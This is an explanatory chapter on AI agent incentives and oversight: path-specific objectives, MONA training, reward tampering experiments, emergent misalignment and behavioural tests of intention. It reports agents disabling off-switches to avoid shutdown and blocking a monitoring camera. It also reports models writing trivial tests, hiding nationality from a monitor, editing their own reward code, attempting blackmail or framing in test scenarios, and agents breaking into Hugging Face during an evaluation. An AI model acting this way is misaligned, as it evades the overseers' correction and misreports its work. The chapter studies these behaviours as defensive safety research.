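A path-specific objective includes the reset used in the test for a control incentive. In the diagram of that objective, no arrow runs from the agent's actions or the robust state into the delicate state $Z$. No path therefore leads from the decision to $Z$, so by the path criterion the agent has no control incentive on $Z$.

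Suppose the designers of the diamond-delivering agent treat its off-switch as delicate and make delivering a diamond the default action, which leaves the switch working. Delivering a diamond in round 1 is still worth $1 + 2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that a working switch stops the agent. Disabling the switch is now worth only $2(1-p)$, because the agent plans as if the switch still worked. The agent therefore delivers the diamond at every value of $p$. Without the path-specific objective, it would disable the switch whenever $p$ was above one half.

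The choice of default action can change what the recommender shows. If the default is apolitical posts, the recommender scores every option as if the user were calm and chooses apolitical posts, which get 4 clicks while political posts get 3. If the default is political posts, it scores every option as if the user were agitated and chooses political posts, which get 8 clicks while apolitical posts get 5. It has no incentive to control the user's opinions in either case, but with the second default it still agitates the user. Designers therefore need a default whose effects on the delicate state are acceptable.

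Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the delicate variables. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy the designers trust. If that is too difficult, designers can use a rule for how the variables normally change, or hold them at their current values. The values must not depend on the agent's current action, because that would restore the path.

A path-specific objective differs from an impact penalty, which makes the agent try not to influence the variable. Ward and colleagues point out that a recommender with an impact penalty may try to stop a user from developing new interests, since these would move the user's preferences away from the baseline. A path-specific objective gives the recommender no reason to encourage or prevent new interests, but also no reason to avoid creating an echo chamber. Adding an impact penalty to discourage echo chambers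 would bring back some of the bad incentives.

### The ice cream and the drifting readers

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method on an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can clear the way by pushing the person into the river. The researchers treated the person's position as delicate and had the agent calculate as if the person stayed on the path. The last column shows the total after subtracting 11 points for pushing the person, a penalty the agents did not receive.

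| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | pushes the person, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | takes the long path unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 on average | 0.9 on average |

The path-specific agent gains nothing by pushing, because it calculates as if the person would still be in the way afterwards. The third agent sometimes pushes the person by accident and then takes the short path. It responds to the person's actual position but does not move the person in order to get the ice cream.

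The second experiment used a simulated recommender built by David Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks choose the articles and earn a point for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This selection can favour networks that make users' tastes more predictable.

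Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the networks to build loyalty by giving good recommendations. They changed the score used to choose which networks to keep, so that it excluded the networks' effects on preferences. Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, preferences drifted less than with the ordinary score, while loyalty changed as much and the networks predicted clicks about as accurately. Training took less than 15% longer.

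But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they show the same topics repeatedly. The method therefore needs the delicate variables to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet. One example of accidental harm is enough to prove that a variable is unstable, but they have no general way to prove that one is stable.

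The designers also need to know the causal graph and to observe the delicate variables at least partly, which is hard for beliefs and preferences. They have to decide which variables count as delicate, which can be a moral question. When delicate and robust variables affect each other over several steps, the designers cannot determine from experiments alone how much of an action's effect passes through the delicate ones, so they need a simulator or further assumptions.

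### One step at a time

A designer has to think of the off-switch before protecting it this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") for cases where nobody can predict what an agent will exploit. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward for unwanted behaviour through a plan with at least two necessary steps.

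Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. A MONA agent in state $s$ chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

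In the diamond example, a MONA agent with no approval reward delivers a diamond in round 1 however likely shutdown is, because disabling the switch earns no reward in that round. For the same reason, it would never spend a round charging its battery, even if this let it deliver many more diamonds later. Approval is supposed to fix the charging problem, because an overseer who understands that the agent needs power can give it points for charging.

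The paper's Theorem 3.1 compares the two methods in causal influence diagrams. Here $s_i$ is the state that action $a_i$ leads to directly. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the diagram contains a path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

for every later step $j$, so the agent can have an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent's only utility nodes for the action are $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, and both depend on $s_i$. Control incentives can therefore remain on $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, but not on any later state or reward.

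The proof shows only that the graph allows the remaining incentives, although the theorem states that the agent "has" them. The theorem's negative claim is stronger, because it rules out incentives to control later states whenever the diagram is right. Apart from any incentive to control approval, the agent then has the same incentives at every action as at the last action of an episode, when it can no longer gain from controlling its battery, off-switch or overseer.

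A MONA agent may still carry out a multi-step hack by accident if the first step earns a high reward for some other reason. A trained model may also have goals or habits that this training did not reward.

### Easy tests, hidden nationalities and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let the second step's reward influence what the model learned to do in the first.

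In the first setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. The model given ordinary training learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times using a list already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model got a lower observed reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers so that training had something to improve, and they suspect this affected what the models learned.

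In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

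The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to describe English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, more negatively than Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference. The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the ordinary model to hide nationality, because the model still encoded it indirectly in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it.

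The third setting, Camera Dropbox, concerns sensor tampering in a 4×4 gridworld with two boxes. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

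An example with invented numbers shows why the planning horizon matters. Suppose that after a push towards the hole, the agent can finish the intended task in 3 more steps, for a total reward of 0.97. After a push that blocks the camera, finishing as intended takes 8 more steps and earns 0.92, while getting both boxes into the hole takes 15 and earns 1.85. An agent that adds up all later rewards blocks the camera to get the 1.85. A MONA agent's overseer values each position by how well the intended task could go from there, so the agent compares 0.97 with 0.92 and pushes towards the hole.

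The researchers calculated the best policy for the intended task and used its value at each position as the overseer's approval. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Agents that looked only one step ahead did not block the camera, while agents with long horizons did. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, there was still a horizon at which agents did the task well without tampering.

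The researchers also trained neural networks on this gridworld. According to Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the data released with the original paper show these final rates:

| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA | 99.9% | 0.0% |

MONA also corrected a network that already blocked the camera every time, so it does more than steer exploration away from blocking it. This is good evidence that shortening the horizon removes the incentive, but weaker evidence that people could use the method on hard tasks, because the gridworld's overseer already knew the best intended move from every position.

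### The overseer's foresight

A MONA agent won't learn a good plan if the overseer can't see why its first step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to find a move like move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. That move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent.

How much performance MONA loses depends on the approval. If the approval equals the future value of each action under the best possible policy, the MONA agent is optimal too. If it equals the future value under an expert's policy, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because it chooses the best next action assuming the expert will take over afterwards. These results assume exact values and perfect optimisation. In 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

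Letting the overseer see what happens next, in order to improve the approval, can restore the incentive that MONA was meant to remove. The researchers tried this with the loan applications by giving each summary to a separate, fixed copy of the model and using the quality of the copy's decision as approval. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions. In the diagram, approval now depends on a later state, so the incentive returns through the path $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to r^A_i$.

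Consulting better forecasters can cause a similar problem. If the overseer used a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was promising. Approval is safest when it depends only on whether the overseer can see how the action would help, but this also limits the agent most.

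Heath, an independent researcher, tested learned approval. Two classifiers estimated how likely an action was to lead to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the difference between the estimates served as approval. The best run produced no reward hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour. Heath attributes the low rate of intended behaviour to too little training, since the run lasted 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original work. The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval prevents it, because an agent that rarely completes the task may not have learned to hack it either.

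Even if the overseer has good foresight, the agent has an incentive to make its next action look better than it is. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as code that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and combining MONA with better oversight. For a very capable agent, a safe step might have to be very small.

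### Which paths each design cuts

| Design | What the agent cannot gain by influencing | Where incentives can remain | What designers must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-ignoring planning with the current reward function | later reward functions | the whole state of the world | a private, state-based reward function |
| Predicted clicks | the user's later opinions | predicted clicks | an accurate model of the original user |
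| Path-specific objective | the listed delicate variables | every unlisted variable on a path to reward | a list, a causal model and a suitable default |
| MONA | states and rewards after the next state | the next state, its reward and the approval | an overseer who can judge actions in advance |

In their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues treat current-reward-function optimisation and the predicted-click design as special cases of their method. Each design holds a delicate variable fixed, the reward function in the first and the user's preferences in the second.

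The general method can protect the reward function more fully. In the earlier example of overseers who watch the total reward on a screen, a current-reward-function agent raises its reward parameter at $p = 0.6$, because doing so keeps the machine running and is worth 2 points, compared with 1.8 for delivering a diamond. If the parameter is delicate and the default is to deliver, the agent plans as if the parameter and the number on the screen had not changed. Raising the parameter is then worth only 0.8, so the agent delivers the diamond.

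But the agent can still avoid shutdown by any route the designers have not listed. Suppose the off-switch is delicate and the agent can spend round 1 persuading the overseers never to use it. This is worth 2 points, so the agent does it whenever $p$ is above one half, the same threshold above which it would disable the switch if the switch were not delicate. The designers can add the overseers' beliefs to the list, but the agent might then copy itself to a machine without a switch. They cannot list everything that affects the delivery of diamonds, because the agent would then have no reason to deliver any.

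A MONA agent with no approval reward would reject all these options without needing a list of them, since none delivers a diamond in round 1. With an approval reward, its choice depends on the overseer. Suppose $p = 0.6$ and the overseer accurately values the later rounds at 0.8 if the agent delivers a diamond first, so that delivering it earns a total of 1.8. The agent will disable the switch instead if it can pass this off as routine maintenance and get 2 points of approval for it.

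## Whether trained systems act on these incentives

Every result so far concerns the optimal policy for a stated objective. The MONA experiments showed that training responds to the objective, but the trained model may have learned to pursue something else. Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis of reward tampering to the training objective, so their proofs do not cover a model that pursues a different one.

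A small example comes from the video game CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left end of a level and earns reward for collecting a coin, normally at the right end. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play it and then moved the coin. Ward and colleagues recount that the agent still played skillfully but ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

Two diagrams fit what this agent did in training. Its utility depends on getting the coin in one and on reaching the right-hand end of the level in the other. Whenever the agent reached the end of a training level it also got the coin, so rewarding the agent could not favour one goal over the other. The path criterion is correct for both diagrams, but only the first admits a control incentive on the coin.

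The same thing could happen to a design that removes the incentive to tamper. Suppose developers train the diamond-delivering agent to score the future with its current reward function, and a display in the room always shows the number of diamonds in the goal area. The agent could learn to aim for a high number on the display. If it later found a way to alter the display directly, it would have an incentive to do so, even though its training objective creates none. Conversely, a model trained on observed reward may never learn to pursue reward.

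### Whether trained agents aim at reward

The arguments of Cohen and colleagues and of Bengio and colleagues concern agents that plan to maximise the reward they will receive. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training produces such agents. Sceptics point to what reward does in a policy-gradient method, a common type of reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, a model with weights $w$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ and receives reward $R$, and the training program then changes the weights by

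$$\Delta w = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s).$$

The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more likely, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The reward only scales this step, so a reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of 1. The formula doesn't require the model to represent reward or to prefer more of it. Training strengthens whatever processing led to the action, which could be an interest in diamonds, a habit of moving right or an interest in reward. Sceptics compare this with people, who come to value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

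That argument applies only to methods that use reward to adjust the weights. A system that predicts the results of its actions and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward does optimise reward, by design. Those who expect reward-maximising agents think that very capable systems will have to plan this way.

Language models weaken the sceptical case for another reason. An agent that learns from scratch has no concept of reward early in training, so other motives can develop first. A language model learns about reward, and about ways to maximise it, from text before its reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about how to get more reward and this works, training will strengthen that reasoning.

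In late 2025, sceptics argued that the frequent reward hacking of current models does not settle whether they aim at reward. Most of the known cases are unintended ways to meet a task's specification, such as a program that returns stored answers to the tests. A model aiming for reward would write this program, but so would a model aiming only to pass the tests, regardless of the reward computed afterwards. A model's written reasoning can be just as ambiguous. If it writes that a step will earn more reward, it may be aiming for the reward or using it as a clue to what the task requires.

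Some cases are close to the boundary between reward-function tampering and reward-input tampering. Suppose a model has to make a function run faster and overwrites the timer so that it always reads zero. This is closer to reward-input tampering because the timer, like the camera in the earlier gridworld, supplies information to the reward function.

An intermediate view is that recent models pursue whatever they take to count as solving the task. That goal is closer to the reward than to the designers' intention, but it need not give a model any reason to seize the reward program. While working on a task, such a model could be dangerous for much the same reasons as a reward maximiser. It would have less reason to defend a reward signal indefinitely, which is the behaviour Cohen and colleagues fear. The sceptics seem right that the definition of reinforcement learning does not imply that trained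 models maximise reward, so experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model aims at it.

### An early experiment on reward tampering

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. In the mildest, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave the model access to a version of its own code, which it could edit to increase its reward, but they never trained it in this setting.

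The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the tampering in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful, without the earlier tasks, never attempted it in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

Retraining the model not to flatter users greatly reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. Training it to be harmless made no significant difference.

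A model that reliably aimed at its reward signal would have edited the code much more often than this one did. But the results do show that a model can learn to tamper without ever being rewarded for tampering. The researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty in the earlier tasks, told the model it was in training, and let it plan in a scratchpad it was supposed to believe nobody would read. Anthropic made no claim about how the production models of 2024 would behave in realistic situations, and thought those models probably had little awareness of their own circumstances. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often later models tamper.

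### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

A diagram of a programming task can show why cheating on the tests would earn reward, but not what else a model will do after training has taught it to cheat, because that behavior comes from changes to the model's weights. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a language model trained to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws also gave harmful or deceptive answers in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment", and it can also follow from reward hacking.

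In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems. They had made the tests incorrect, so an honest solution would fail, and left loopholes that let the model pass anyway. They then used an automated auditor and two fixed scenarios to examine how the model behaved in other situations.

In one scenario, a company is about to install a monitoring system that can detect misaligned models, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to stop the installation. In the other, the model is a trading assistant whose firm will expand the model's role if one more human manager breaks the rules, and the model could invent a violation. Misbehaviour would protect the model from oversight or give it more influence, so these scenarios test for something close to power-seeking.

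Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that describes cheating as acceptable during training. With this instruction, the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to.

The instruction did not change the tests, the loopholes or the rewards, so cheating earned the same reward with or without it. The incentives in the programming task therefore do not easily explain the difference in the model's later behaviour. The difference is easier to explain if the model had already learned, from the text it was trained on, to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and the instruction weakened that association.

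Jose and Stastny also tried to change the association in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards its responses were favourable to reward hacking, even when an opponent argued against it. But once the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. Part of this increase came from the documents alone, which made the model misbehave more in the monitoring scenario before any reinforcement learning.

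A different set of documents, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, had the intended effect. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents gave more answers based on consequences to ethical questions, whereas learning to cheat barely changed the original model's answers. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association more easily than override an existing one. Their experiments used one model and one training environment, with four or five runs per condition.

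The link is less consistent in other models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute, using prompts that described the loopholes but asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most training settings, but their other behaviour varied widely. One version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 27% of trials, while the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed little increase in misalignment. When the researchers combined those prompts with earlier training on documents about reward hacking, GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned than before. Jose and Stastny note that this group also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

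Golechha and colleagues also found cases in which a model worked towards an honest solution in its written reasoning and then cheated. Anyone who relies on written reasoning to explain a model's actions could therefore miss the cheating.

These experiments show that learning to cheat on a task can make some models more likely to seek influence or avoid oversight, but not that it generally does. The models did not need to alter a reward function for this to happen. Protecting the reward program may therefore not remove this cause of power-seeking if a model can still earn reward by cheating on tests.

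### Finding an agent's reasons by fixing an outcome

An agent that disables its off-switch to keep delivering diamonds looks the same as one that does it to keep receiving points. Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test of intention that could help to tell these reasons apart. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent was acting at least partly to bring about that outcome.

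Let $\Gamma(\mathcal{M})$ be the policy that a system follows in an environment $\mathcal{M}$, and call that policy $\pi$. Leaving aside the refinement for particular random circumstances, the system behaviourally intends the outcomes of a set of variables $Y$ if

$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{Y_\pi}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_{Y_\pi}$ is the same environment with the variables in $Y$ held at the values they would have had under $\pi$. No smaller set may produce a change.

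Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their belief-based definition if the system acts optimally after every intervention and chooses $\pi$ over an alternative only when $\pi$ is strictly better. Real systems meet the optimality condition only approximately, so a change of policy is evidence of intention but not proof.

In CoinRun, the tester can place the coin directly in front of the agent to guarantee that the agent gets it. The original agent still goes to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in many places does not head for the end, which indicates that it intended to get the coin.

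Ward and colleagues applied the same idea to GPT-4 by changing its prompts. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

In a game, GPT-4 had to get the user to say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation once the user said the word, but continued if the user said "apple" instead. When the rules required the user to say "monkey" first, GPT-4 steered toward "monkey" and then "banana", so the test can also detect instrumental goals.

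The test can mislead because telling a model that an outcome is already guaranteed can also change other things that affect its response. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it and named the explosive in English. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text was about until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach this. Or it may have recognised the text, and the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful, in which case the intention may have been real.

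### Telling tampering from control for the task

The off-switch example shows how the test might distinguish an agent that cares about reward from one that cares about the task. With a 0.6 chance of shutdown, disabling the switch was worth 2, and delivering a diamond first was worth 1.8. If the agent cannot alter its reward parameter, these values are the same whether it cares about the points it receives or the diamonds themselves, so it disables the switch either way. A tester can then guarantee what the agent would have gained in the last two rounds.

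| What the tester guarantees | Agent that wants points | Agent that wants diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | disables the switch | disables the switch |
| 2 points for the later rounds, whatever happens to the diamonds | delivers a diamond | disables the switch |
| 2 diamonds in the later rounds, whatever happens to the agent | delivers a diamond | delivers a diamond |

Once the later points are guaranteed, an agent that wants points can deliver a diamond in round 1 and collect 3 points in total, so it leaves the switch alone. This guarantee does not help an agent that wants diamonds. Guaranteeing the diamonds would not distinguish the two agents, because the scoring program gives points for diamonds however they arrive, so the tester has to guarantee the points without supplying the diamonds.

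The tester could also use this test to find out why an agent tampers. The delivery robot overwrites its reward program to make room for a better map, so it would gain nothing by doing this if the tester stored the map somewhere else. An agent that rewrites the program to raise its score would still have a reason to do so.

Tampering and control of the world can also serve each other. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a shorter post of the same title that some agents gave other reasons, including finding solutions to their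 tasks and obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials.

The test would be harder to apply to a capable model than to the agents in the table. The model has to believe that its score is guaranteed, and it may never have encountered such a guarantee in training. It may also recognise the test and behave differently because of it. A model that keeps disabling its off-switch after the tester guarantees its score may be pursuing diamonds, or it may not believe the tester.

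### Objections to inferring goals from behaviour

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure objectively whether a system pursues a goal. They mainly criticise a measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which rates a system as more goal-directed the better its decisions can be predicted by assuming that it maximises some utility. Their running example is a mouse in a maze that may or may not be looking for cheese.

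Some of their objections concern cases in which behaviour contains no information about goals. If a maze has no cheese, no route is better than any other, so a mouse that wants cheese may behave just like one that wanders at random. This is less of a problem for Ward and colleagues' test. Fixing an outcome that the system could not affect does not change its situation, so its policy should not change either, and the test does not attribute an intention.

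Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Each goal fits the same run through the maze, and one can always add another detail to the goal. A tester can distinguish two goals by setting up a situation that satisfies one but not the other, but only after thinking of both. For a language model, "get a high score", "pass the tests" and "satisfy the user" may coincide in every situation the tester tries.

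Rajcic and Søgaard also object to modelling one agent in an environment that does not respond to its strategy. If two mice compete for the cheese, each must consider what the other will do, including whether an odd move is a bluff. Methods for such problems exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same difficulty arises when a model and its overseers try to predict each other, and Ward and colleagues' single-decision theorems do not solve it.

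Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these difficulties that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. For safety, a good fit may be enough if the model predicts what the system will do when its score is guaranteed or its off-switch is within reach. But a model can fit everything observed so far and still fail in a new situation. In CoinRun, "collect the coin" predicted the agent's behaviour as well as "go to the end of the level" until researchers moved the coin.
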